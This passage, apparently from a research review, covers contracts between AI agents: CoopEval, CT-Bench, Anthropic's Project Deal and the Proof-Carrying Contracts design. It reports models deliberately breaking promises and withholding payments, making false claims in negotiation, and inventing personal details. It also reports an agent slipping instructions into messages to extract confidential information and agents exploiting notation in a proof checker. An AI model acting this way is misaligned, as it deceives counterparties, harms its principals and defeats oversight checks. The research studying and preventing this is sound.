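| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
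| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts came first overall, but much of their lead came from the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma they were barely ahead of mediation, and in the trust game both repetition and mediation did better. The number of players is a likely reason. In a repeated game with three players, a player can punish a free-rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the third player, whereas a contract can charge the free-rider alone.

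In the trust game, the two players' payoffs add up to 20 whenever the investor invests, whether or not the partner shares. The average payoff therefore shows how often models invested, but not how often their partners shared.

In the traveller's dilemma, "cooperation" means that two sellers keep the price at 5, which their customers would call price-fixing.

#### Why reputation did so badly

Reputation produced poor results in CoopEval even though every agent kept its record throughout, so the short-lived agents that worry Wyse and colleagues can't be the explanation. Models defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good record brought no reward.

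Models cooperated less with the fuller record than with the simple one, and in the prisoner's dilemma they also tended to cooperate less when the history was longer. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories poorly. That wouldn't explain why models cooperated more when a further round was less likely, which is the opposite of what theory predicts.

#### What happens when better players spread

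Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. All six models started with equal shares, and the shares of the more successful ones grew over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99.2% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 99.9% |

With no mechanism, the more cooperative models lost out and everyone became poorer. With any of the other three, selection favoured cooperation and the lead of contracts disappeared. (Tewolde and colleagues could not run the simulation for reputation, because its partners kept changing.)

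The main advantage of contracts in CoopEval is therefore that they work even in a mixed population. Among capable players, repetition works about as well and requires no enforcement. A buyer that sends the same seller a file every week may not need a payment clause, but one that hires a stranger once probably does.

However, the simulation only changed the shares of six existing models, so it could not produce an agent built to exploit contracts. Tewolde and colleagues leave specially built agents to later work.

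### Where the contracts failed

#### Proposals that paid too little

In CoopEval's contracts, a player's incentive depends on the gap between the payment for cooperating and the payment for defecting. A contract that pays 5 points for cooperating and charges 8 for defecting has a gap of 13. In the public goods game, any gap above 0.5 makes cooperation the better choice. The prisoner's dilemma needs a gap above 1. The trust game needs about 10, because a partner who keeps the proceeds gets 20 instead of 10.

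The models' success in drafting contracts followed the same order. Their proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case, and better in some, 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the shortfall in the prisoner's dilemma came from Qwen3-30B, whose contracts only made mutual cooperation an equilibrium. With this type of contract, that happens only when the gap is exactly 1, so the player has no reason to prefer either action. In the trust game, Claude succeeded 83% of the time and the other models between 50% and 67%.

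A group needs only one good draft if its members recognise it. In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70 to 90% of the time, and the models signed the winning contract even more often. The trust game was again an exception, with fewer unanimously approved proposals.

#### Signing a contract and then paying under it

The payments in a contract add up to zero, so one player can earn more than the cooperative payoff only at another's expense. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of the cooperative payoff, while GPT-4o averaged 45%. In the trust game, where mutual cooperation pays 10, Gemini averaged 10.9 and Qwen3-30B averaged 6.1.

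Some of the losses came from generosity. Claude averaged 0.85 ± 0.62 in the public goods game, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected without a contract. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" and note that the problem usually went away once models that occasionally defected became rare. Because the uncertainty is so wide, a few runs with large payments could explain much of the shortfall.

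Weaker models sometimes misjudged the game. GPT-4o could work out that one action was best in every case and then choose at random to "stay unpredictable". This would be expensive under a contract with a large gap. A small firm with a cheap agent could sign terms that look fair and still lose money to a better-equipped counterparty because its agent failed to take the action that the contract rewarded.

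In another game, the stag hunt, contracts helped less than the other four mechanisms. The best reply to cooperation in this game is to cooperate, so the players only have to coordinate on the better outcome, which is worth 5 points each. The models averaged 3.7 with no mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediation, 4.8 with repetition and about 4.9 with either form of reputation. Qwen3-30B did no better with contracts than with no mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. If so, the problem should shrink with newer models, since all six tested date from 2024 and 2025.

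### What the theory does not promise

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts can support any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. A contract can do this by requiring every player to pay a large sum to anyone who plays the agreed action. But this result is much weaker than the 2022 theorem, and universal defection remains an equilibrium in CoopEval. If the seller expects the buyer to reject every contract, signing has no effect, so the seller loses nothing by refusing too.

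The procedure explains the difference. The second company's answer always matters when it alone decides whether the first company's proposal takes effect, but when both must sign at the same time, either can make the other's signature worthless by not signing. CoopEval's contracts also can't include the fee from the buyer's proposal above, because both players face the same price list, so the payments cancel out if both cooperate in a two-player game. This protects a weak negotiator from the lopsided split that the 2022 theorem allows.

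#### Promises that nobody else has to accept

Payments can also fail when each player makes binding promises on its own. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000; journal version 2005), Jackson and Wilkie let each player announce before the game what it will pay the other for which actions. In their example, Ann and Ben (names added) each decide whether to contribute to something they share. They get 2 each if both contribute and nothing if neither does. If only one contributes, that person loses 1 and the other gains 4.

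No set of promises makes joint contribution stable, even if Ann and Ben each offer to pay the other to contribute. Ann can promise Ben slightly more than 1 if he contributes and she doesn't, which covers his loss and leaves her with almost 3. She can also promise him a very large sum if both contribute. Ben then gains by contributing whether or not she does, and Ann avoids the large payment by not contributing. Whatever Ben has promised, Ann can adjust her own promises to get almost 3 or more, and Ben can do the same to her. Together they can produce only 4, so at least one of them can always gain by changing their promises.

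Jackson and Wilkie conclude that side payments do not always lead to efficient outcomes, even with full information, free contracting and perfect enforcement. Side payments can even make outcomes inefficient in a game that has an efficient equilibrium without them.

Tewolde and colleagues summarise this result as ruling out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. That is true for Jackson and Wilkie's payoffs but not for CoopEval's. In CoopEval's game, a seller that wants to defect while the buyer cooperates has to pay the buyer more than 1 of the 3 it earns, which leaves it with less than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation. When each company promises to pay the other 1.5 if it alone defects, neither gains by changing its promise.

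In CoopEval, a contract takes effect only if every player signs it, so no player can rewrite the game alone. Economists have proposed other procedures. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) has players build up their promises in increments. In *Alternate contracts for side payments*, players take turns making offers, which supports more efficient outcomes of a certain kind than simultaneous offers do.

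#### Free and perfect enforcement

Jackson and Wilkie assume that a court can observe every action, and they expect bonding agents and outside adjudicators to appear where private promises are not enough. CoopEval goes further and makes the experiment's own software the enforcer. The software can always detect a defection because the model chooses its action from a list. In the data job, someone would have to check whether two million records are clean, and the seller could dispute the result.

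The models also always have enough points to pay, and the prompts set no limit on payments, so a model can deter defection by promising an enormous sum, but a seller with 18 dollars on deposit can't credibly promise 500. A point is also worth the same to every player, whereas a refund of 180 dollars may be worth much less to the buyer than a clean file on the 14th.

CoopEval's 80% therefore measures how well models draft, choose and follow payment terms when enforcement costs nothing. The models submitted their numbers and voted without discussing the terms, so the result doesn't show how well they bargain.

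## Contracts that language models negotiate themselves: CT-Bench and Project Deal

In CoopEval, the models drafted contracts by writing numbers next to actions, without discussing them. Agents trading in the real world would negotiate first and then have to carry out what they agreed. Wyse and colleagues published CT-Bench, a game for studying this, in July 2026. A few months earlier, in Project Deal, Anthropic had let its Claude models haggle over its employees' belongings.

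### Promises to pay for a partner's moves

Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. The start and the goal are green, seven of the other squares are red, and seven are blue. To step onto a square, a player gives up one chip of that square's colour. Red has 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue has 14 blue and 2 green, so between the start and the goal a player without help can step only on squares of its own colour. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't gets nothing.

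In the main version of the game, players can't hand over chips in advance. They can only promise to pay for some of their partner's later moves, and they decide whether to keep that promise when the partner reaches the square. This is a hold-up problem. Suppose each player needs two chips from the other. If both keep their promises, each spends six chips and ends with 70 points. If Blue pays for Red's two moves and Red then refuses to pay for Blue's, Red ends with 80 points and Blue with 0.

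CT-Bench has 80 boards. On the 20 independent boards, each player can reach the goal using only its own chips. On the 20 mutually dependent boards, neither player can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the 40 asymmetric boards, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue can't.

Six models from 2025 each played against a copy of themselves on every board. Their prompts included an instruction to be selfish and the best path for both players, so the game tests bargaining more than route-finding. Without a contract, the models broke 32% of their promises on average, but the rates varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1%, Llama Maverick 13%, GPT-4.1 23%, Qwen-3-235B 39%, Llama Scout 53% and Qwen-3-30B 94%. A company that knew only that its counterparty was an AI agent would therefore have little idea whether to expect a promised payment.

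### Three ways to write the agreement

In the contract versions, the players first negotiated for up to eight turns. Wyse and colleagues tried three forms of contract, and the software enforced all three. The players could also make ordinary promises.

| Form | Example clause | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coded coverage | `"(2,0)": {"giver": "P-Red", "receiver": "P-Blue", "color": "Red"}` | Software moves the chip when Blue steps on the square |
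| Ordinary-language coverage | "At (2,0) I'll give you a red chip" | A judge model decides at each move whether the agreement covers it |
| Division of points | `"p-blue_reaches_goal": {"giver": "P-Blue", "receiver": "P-Red", "amount": "18"}` | Software transfers the points at the end |

For the two coded forms, the judge model, Qwen-3-235B, turns the conversation into a short structured record that both players must confirm. Under coded coverage, a player that owes a chip and has none of that colour left has its score reduced to zero. In the ordinary-language form, the judge makes no record and rereads the whole negotiation each time a player tries to move. The third form gives each player a reason to help its partner finish, without changing the moves themselves.

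One published negotiation, between two copies of GPT-4.1 on a mutually dependent board, illustrates the quality of the bargaining. Red first offered a red chip for a blue square, where it would have been useless. Blue noticed the mistake but also claimed, falsely, that it could reach the goal alone. Red agreed and added a green chip that Blue didn't need but that was worth 5 points to it. Red had no reason to make this concession, but both accepted the deal, and software can enforce it exactly as written.

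### Which contracts helped, and whom

The table gives averages over all boards and models. Joint reward is the two players' total as a share of 140, the most they could earn together.

| | Joint reward | Both players finish | Promises broken | Contracts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.77 | 60% | 32% | |
| Coded coverage | 0.89 | 79% | 29% | 80% |
| Ordinary-language coverage | 0.75 | 57% | 33% | 87% |
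| Division of points | 0.78 | 62% | 30% | 92% |

Only coded coverage clearly helped. The software guaranteed some of the chips, so the models had less need to trust each other and made 38% fewer promises. Coded coverage hardly changed how often they broke the promises they still made.

The gain also came mainly from the three of the six models that performed worst without a contract. Joint reward rose from 0.52 to 0.82 for Qwen-3-30B, from 0.66 to 0.90 for Qwen-3-235B and from 0.72 to 0.88 for GPT-4.1. For the other three, it changed by 0.02 or less. One of these, Llama Maverick, had almost no room to improve because it was already at 0.97.

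In a version where Wyse and colleagues let players swap chips on the spot, coded coverage raised joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84. This fits the theory of hold-up, under which a contract is worth most when one side has to perform before the other.

On the asymmetric boards, coded coverage raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the score of the stronger player, Red. This is strange because the models were instructed to cooperate only if they strictly benefited. In 49% of these contracts, each side covered the same number of squares, although Red could have finished without help. Wyse and colleagues suggest that a better deal for Red would have required working out the terms and a new route together, and that the models settled for an even split instead.

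Points are easier to bargain over, and Red used its position to get them. On 39% of the asymmetric boards, only one player stood to receive any points from the other. In one game, Red demanded all 20 points of Blue's finishing bonus, settled for 18 and gave nothing in return. GPT-4.1, playing Red, negotiated a net 12.9 points when it could see Blue's position and chips, and 5.1 when it couldn't. If a buyer's agent reveals that the company has no other way to get its file cleaned by the 14th, the buyer should expect to pay more.

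On asymmetric boards, contracts of every form rarely left both sides better off than playing alone. The highest rate was 10%, for contracts that divided the points.

### Why ordinary language did worse

On mutually dependent boards, both players finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time with coded coverage. With an enforced contract of the same kind in ordinary language, both finished only 46% of the time, less often than with no contract.

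Errors by the judge don't seem to explain the gap. Of 1,155 moves that it approved under a contract, it approved 3 by mistake, each time confusing a square with a nearby one. This check doesn't detect moves that the judge wrongly refused, but players got about the same number of squares covered under both forms, so wrongful refusals probably don't explain the gap either.

The average contract of either form covered about 1.3 of the 2 squares each player needed, so players still had to arrange the rest through ordinary promises. They proposed 3.0 such arrangements per game and accepted 1.4 when the contract was in code, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted when it was in ordinary language. Models with ordinary-language contracts acted as if the negotiation had settled more than it had. When they turned down a deal, they gave the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared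 with 74% for models with coded contracts.

Wyse and colleagues attribute this to the language of the contract, but another difference between the two forms could explain it equally well. Players with a coded contract had seen and confirmed a list of squares, and a player that reads a list with one red square can work out that a second is missing. The other players had only a long negotiation full of offers, some of them withdrawn. A plain-English list with the same confirmation step would separate the two explanations, but CT-Bench has no such version. Under either explanation, two agents would benefit from writing down exactly what each owes and confirming it after they negotiate.

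### Copies, strangers and newer models

When a model plays a copy of itself, its partner is equally capable and honest, so Haiku, which keeps its promises, always plays a partner that does the same. Wyse and colleagues also ran a smaller test on the mutually dependent boards, pairing GPT-4.1 with two other models. The scores below are averages, with Red's first.

| Red and Blue | No contract | Coded coverage |
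|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 and 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0 and 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 |

Without a contract, Haiku kept every promise to GPT-4.1, which broke between a fifth and a third of its own and ended 7 to 9 points ahead. When Qwen-3-30B, the weakest model in the group, moved first, it did far better against GPT-4.1 than against itself. It took the help it needed to finish but kept only 6 of its 102 promises. So a less capable agent can exploit a more capable one if it is also less honest.

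Coded coverage improved the poor results in games with Qwen-3-30B. In games between GPT-4.1 and Haiku, it nearly removed the reward for breaking promises but lowered their combined score from about 130 to 120. Two agents that mostly cooperate anyway may do worse by binding themselves to a mediocre contract.

These models are old, and the game has two players, one round and free enforcement. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested newer models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol). In their test, a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary language, which nobody enforces. They then spend eleven weeks alternating between payments and deliveries, while ingredient prices change, food spoils and suppliers send less than the caterer ordered.

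When told only to maximise their own payoff, the models broke contracts in 16 to 90% of games against a partner programmed to comply as long as they did. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate, 90%. As the customer, it typically received all the food and then withheld the last payment. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, and a preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate. When the prompts told them not to breach first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 3 and 13%. On this evidence, better models do not remove the need for enforcement, although a company can largely get an honest agent through its instructions.

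Sajja and colleagues also found that the models accepted deals that left them worse off than no deal 15% of the time, mostly where prices and deliveries were least predictable. None of the contracts had terms for what should happen if something went wrong, such as letting the caterer make up a short delivery the following week.

### What a contract leaves out

Even a careful drafter can't write a complete contract, one that states what each party owes in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) summarizes the reasons economists and lawyers have found. People can't imagine every situation, thinking through the ones they can imagine costs money, and a court may be unable to verify some of the facts. The paper gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. It states no exceptions, but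 the parties don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

Parties leave some gaps in a contract deliberately. They may expect to know more later and prefer to renegotiate then, or to let a court decide with better information. One party may also not mention a risk because doing so would reveal something it knows.

People can live with such contracts because much of the agreement lies outside the text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. When a vase is in her way, she walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that custom and the courts would hold her responsible for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. A rule about protecting vases wouldn't solve the problem, because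 the vase wouldn't matter if the boxes contained medical equipment for injured people.

Their paper treats the goals that designers give to machines as incomplete contracts, and it doesn't cover contracts between two companies' agents. One part of the problem has probably become easier since 2018. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people expect of each other, and a current model could very likely infer that it should avoid the vase. But an agent can still break terms it has understood, as the customers did when they withheld their last payment. The worker has a job and a reputation to lose, while an agent will often have neither unless its principal supplies them.

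Coded terms get almost none of this outside support. Suppose the two companies in the data job sign the hash of an acceptance test, and four days before the deadline the postal service replaces the postcodes of a whole region. The seller delivers addresses with the old postcodes, which pass the agreed test, and the software releases 180 dollars for a file that the buyer can't use. Because the hash fixes the test, it protects the seller from a harsher one but also prevents a sensible correction. A human judge might well find an unwritten term that addresses must be valid on the day of delivery. Rigid terms can also hurt the seller. In CT-Bench, a player that can't supply a promised chip loses all its points, whatever the reason.

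A second problem with contracts written in code is that they can only reward what the code can measure. Contract theorists have long known that strong rewards for what is easy to measure draw effort away from what isn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of teachers who neglect creative problem-solving when their pay depends on test scores. Similarly, a seller who gets a bonus for each correctly formatted address has little reason to check whether the customer still lives there.

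Neither drawback can appear in CT-Bench, because the board never changes and every rule is known in advance. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that coded contracts may do worse in less predictable settings. The catering game has uncertainty but no enforcement. So neither experiment compares coded contracts with ordinary-language ones when something unforeseen happens, which is when ordinary language should have an advantage.

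### What could fill the gaps

A court, a marketplace with its own rules, or a judge model like the one in CT-Bench but with wider powers could fill gaps in a contract between two agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) provides the best evidence on using a model. Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked people and language models to predict the term. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%.

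About two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations of how deals look, and one third came from the wording of the particular contract. So they were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual. If a company negotiated an unusual term and forgot to write it down, there would be a considerable risk of a model filling in the standard one.

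It is less clear that the result carries over to true gaps, because the parties had negotiated and signed the hidden terms. Arbel and Hoffman argue that the result probably holds for many terms the parties never considered, but there is nothing to check those predictions against. The contracts they studied were also written by people in established trades. A contract between two agents may be only six lines of code, which leaves very little text to reason from. This is a reason to keep a record of the negotiation with the code, so that software can handle ordinary cases and a judge can read the negotiation in unusual ones.

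Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties agree on the model in advance, in a "Choice of Model" clause. The clause would stop each side from shopping for a favourable model after a dispute has begun. It would also let a well-resourced party try out wordings on the chosen model before signing.

### Project Deal

CT-Bench's players had no owners, but the agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, bargained for real people over real things. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with a budget of $100. The agents posted offers in a chat channel, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting their owners. Anthropic notes that it doesn't think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

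The company ran four copies of the market at once. In the copy whose deals took effect, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Honouring the deals depended on arrangements that strangers wouldn't have. Anthropic had promised participants that the exchanges would go ahead, and the participants met at a party to hand over the goods. Anthropic also handled payment, giving each person a gift card for 100 dollars plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent, so no buyer could fail to pay. Buyers and sellers were colleagues who would see each other again at work. Project Deal is therefore evidence that agents can reach agreements that people accept, but it provides very little evidence about whether agents' promises hold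 without such support.

#### The price of a weaker model

Two of the other markets were experiments on unequal bargaining power, and participants didn't carry out the deals. Each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus, and didn't know which model they had. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got an estimated $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the price of a broken folding bike between the same seller and buyer was $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was.

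Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, chance could explain either the split or the lack of a clearer preference. Still, participants could see all four sets of results when they answered, whereas an actual customer would see only one.

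Telling an agent to bargain hard did not significantly change whether items sold or at what price. In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, and again the model mattered more than the instructions. A customer can't easily make up for a weaker agent with a better prompt. CoopEval's payment contracts also moved points from weaker models to stronger ones, but there the gap was visible in the scores.

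#### What the owners agreed to

All participants in Project Deal had agreed to let an agent trade for them, but they had not agreed to any particular trade and did not know which model would make it. In *Project Swap*, after a chat of about five minutes, an agent's ranking of two books matched its owner's 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, but concludes that missing information about the owners limited the market more than poor trading did.

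Agents can also depart from their owners' interests out of courtesy. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), reports that some of the more cooperative agents in the book market knowingly accepted titles their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get a book. The owners were colleagues, so many of them might have approved, but a company would probably not approve if its agent made a similar concession to a supplier's agent that was short of orders. One agent in Project Deal also made up details about moving into a new home while arranging a day out with a dog. In a sale, an agent that invents details could make a false statement about the goods that the buyer then relies on.

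An owner asked to approve each deal would catch the second snowboard. Approval would help less with the bike's price, since people who could compare the results still rated the two models' deals as equally fair. To judge a price, a buyer or seller needs something to compare it with, such as recent sales of similar goods or an offer from a second agent.

Anthropic has since been looking for rules and has asked law firms how lawyers push a client's case while respecting the other side, according to a Financial Times report cited in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026). The company is also considering how often an agent should check back with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents, according to 凤凰网's account of the same report. There is some basis for suspicion. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, and in one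 of them an agent tried to trick its counterpart into revealing confidential information by slipping instructions into its messages.

Anthropic has explored having the user sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The document would give the other side evidence of what the agent may agree to, whether or not the resulting deal is legally binding, and would protect the user against deals outside the rules. For example, the owner of the bike could have signed a document setting a minimum price of $30, and a sale at $38 would have complied.

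## Proof-Carrying Contracts: no action without a proof

Even with a signed minimum price of $30, the agent selling the bike can still accept $20. In October 2026 Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi published a design that would prevent this. Under *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, an agent must prove that an action complies with the contract before the action can run. The paper's subtitle is "commitments AI agents cannot break". The design comes close to this for promises not to do something, but it can't make an agent finish a job.

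### Finding a proof and checking one

The design adapts an idea from the 1990s. Suppose an operating system lets an application supply a packet filter, a small program that picks out the network messages the application wants. The filter runs in the core of the system, where a faulty one could do a lot of damage. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) makes the filter's supplier show that it is safe:

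1. The operating system publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a filter may read.
2. The supplier sends the filter together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The operating system works out from the code and the policy what the proof has to establish.
4. A small checker goes through the proof. If every step is valid, the filter can run any number of times without further checks.

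The operating system doesn't need to identify or trust the supplier. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered filter is still safe.

This works because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but checking 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) tried the method on packet filters, and checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Producing the proofs was the main difficulty, and Necula doubted that proving finished programs safe in this way would scale to realistic programs.

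Language models have made proofs much easier to find. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs as 180 million lines. A model may write a lot of nonsense along the way, but Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out that this doesn't matter, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

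### The travel contract

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate their design with a contract between a family's agent and a travel agency's agent. The agency's agent has to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa, and the family can't inspect how that agent works.

| Term | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Budget | The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees |
| Hotels | Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
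| Passport | It goes only to the consulate |
| Agency's fee | The family puts 300 euros in escrow, separate from the budget |
| Goal | With a confirmed hotel for each night and a granted visa, the agency can collect the 300 euros |
| Termination | The family gets the 300 euros back if the consulate refuses the visa or the contract expires after 30 days |

The ratings come from an "expert", a judge that the parties appoint when they sign. Here the expert is a language model with a fixed prompt, and it rates hotels from photos and reviews.

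The limits on money, hotels and the passport form an invariant, B, which must hold at every moment while the contract runs. If x stands for the current records of the task, the invariant and the goal are:

```
B(x)     ⟺  x.spent ≤ 2000
             ∧  x.discl ⊆ {consulate}
             ∧  ∀(h, n, m) ∈ x.booked:  x.rating(h) ≥ 7

Goal(x)  ⟺  (∀n ∈ {1, 2, 3}  ∃h, m:  (h, n, m) ∈ x.booked)
             ∧  x.visa = granted
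```

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The triple (h, n, m) is a booking of hotel h for night n at m euros, and x.discl is the set of recipients to whom the agent has sent the passport. The amount x.spent goes up when the agent commits money, even if nobody has charged the agent yet.

### One tool call, step by step

The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock, a closed environment that also holds the passport and the escrow. It can act on the outside world only through the contract's five tools, which rate a hotel, book a hotel, download mail, send the passport and claim the fee. Suppose the expert has given Hotel Aurora a rating of 8, and the agent wants to book it for the first night at 900 euros.

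1. The Airlock shows the agent a view of the current state, which includes the task records but hides the passport's contents.
2. The agent requests the booking and attaches a proof.
3. The Airlock forms the statement that the proof must establish, called the obligation. It derives this from the contract, the view and a model of the booking tool, which describes everything the tool might do.
4. The checker examines the proof. If the proof is invalid or establishes something else, nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.
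5. If the proof is valid, the Airlock makes the booking, reads the new state and adds it to a log that both parties can read.

For a tool with input i and a view v, the basic obligation is:

```
∀s:  View(s) = v ∧ C(s)
     ⟹  ∃s′: D(i, s, s′)  ∧  ∀s′: (D(i, s, s′) ⟹ C(s′))
```

C stands for the contract's constraints, which include B while the contract is running. D(i, s, s′) means that, according to the tool's model, a call that starts in state s might pass through or end in state s′. The agent therefore has to show that the constraints hold in every state the call might reach, from every permitted starting state consistent with what the agent can observe.

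Suppose the model allows two results. Either the booking fails and the records stay the same, or it succeeds and the committed amount rises from 0 to 900 euros. Both amounts are below 2,000, Aurora's rating is above 7, and the passport has not been sent anywhere, so the obligation is true and a short proof is enough.

The "∃s′" part requires the tool's model to include at least one possible result for the call. Without it, a call with no results in the model would pass the check, because "every result is acceptable" is true when there are no results, just as every passenger in an empty car is wearing a seat belt.

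Hidden information makes the obligation harder to prove. If the view didn't show how much the agent had committed, the agent would have to prove that the booking was safe even if all 2,000 euros were already committed, which it couldn't do for any booking that wasn't free. The state may also change while the agent looks for a proof. A request therefore specifies how many of the Airlock's own steps may pass before the call runs, and the proof has to cover any changes that could happen during those steps.

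The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, because an agent that could write its own would choose an easy one. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited changes in notation in a system for submitting proofs.

The sample session in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* has an agent with divided loyalties. These are the main requests, leaving out the second and third nights.

| The agent's request | Outcome | Why |
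|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Refused | The hotel has no rating |
| Rate Belvedere | Runs | The expert gives it 5 |
| Rate Belvedere again | Runs | The tool returns the recorded 5 |
| Book Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros | Runs | The booking keeps to every clause |
| Send the passport to an address from an email | Refused | The address isn't the consulate's |
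| Claim the 300 euros | Refused | The visa is still pending |
| Send the passport to the consulate | Runs | The consulate is an approved recipient |
| Claim the 300 euros after the consulate grants the visa | Runs | The goal now holds |

Booking Belvedere would add a hotel without a rating of at least 7 to the records, making B false. The obligation is therefore false too, and a sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement. The early claim to the fee fails for a similar reason, because the agent has to prove Goal(x) to collect it, and Goal(x) is false while the visa is pending.

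The Airlock doesn't detect the commission or the trick in the email, and it doesn't need to. But it can't stop the agent from favouring a partner hotel rated 7 over a cheaper one rated 9, because the contract allows that.

### What the theorems guarantee

The commitment guarantee, which the paper calls "anytime compliance", is that C holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, even in the middle of a call. It covers malicious agents and any sequence of requests and attempted proofs. It relies on four assumptions:

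- The checker accepts only proofs of true statements.
- The tool models include everything that can happen to the records during a call.
- The Airlock's own steps start the contract in a permitted state and keep it in one.
- The Airlock runs as specified.

The argument is by induction. The contract starts in a permitted state, and each accepted call or step of the Airlock passes only through permitted states, so the next call or step also starts in a permitted state.

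The Airlock needs steps of its own because a contract can go wrong while the agent does nothing. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs cloud computing jobs on a budget. Suppose the budget is 100 dollars, the jobs cost 10 dollars an hour, shutting them down takes up to half an hour, and the Airlock checks every quarter of an hour. It may wait only if the bill would stay within budget after another quarter of an hour and a shutdown:

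bill + 10 × (0.25 + 0.5) ≤ 100

When the bill is 92 dollars, the left side is 99.5, so the Airlock waits. Fifteen minutes later, the bill may be 94.5 dollars and the left side 102, so the Airlock stops the jobs, and the final bill is at most 99.5 dollars. Ye and Tan's software, by contrast, could halt an agent only after a call had taken it over budget.

The completion guarantee concerns how a contract ends. A contract in the paper's standard form can end in at most one of three ways:

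| Ending | What has happened | In the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| Void | The conditions for starting did not hold | The escrow never arrived, so the agent made no calls |
| Settled | The agreed settlement ran from a state in which the goal held | The agency receives 300 euros |
| Terminated | The Airlock found a condition for ending the contract | The family gets its 300 euros back |

If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock starts settlement or termination by then. Settlement doesn't need the family's approval, which is how the design deals with the hold-up problem.

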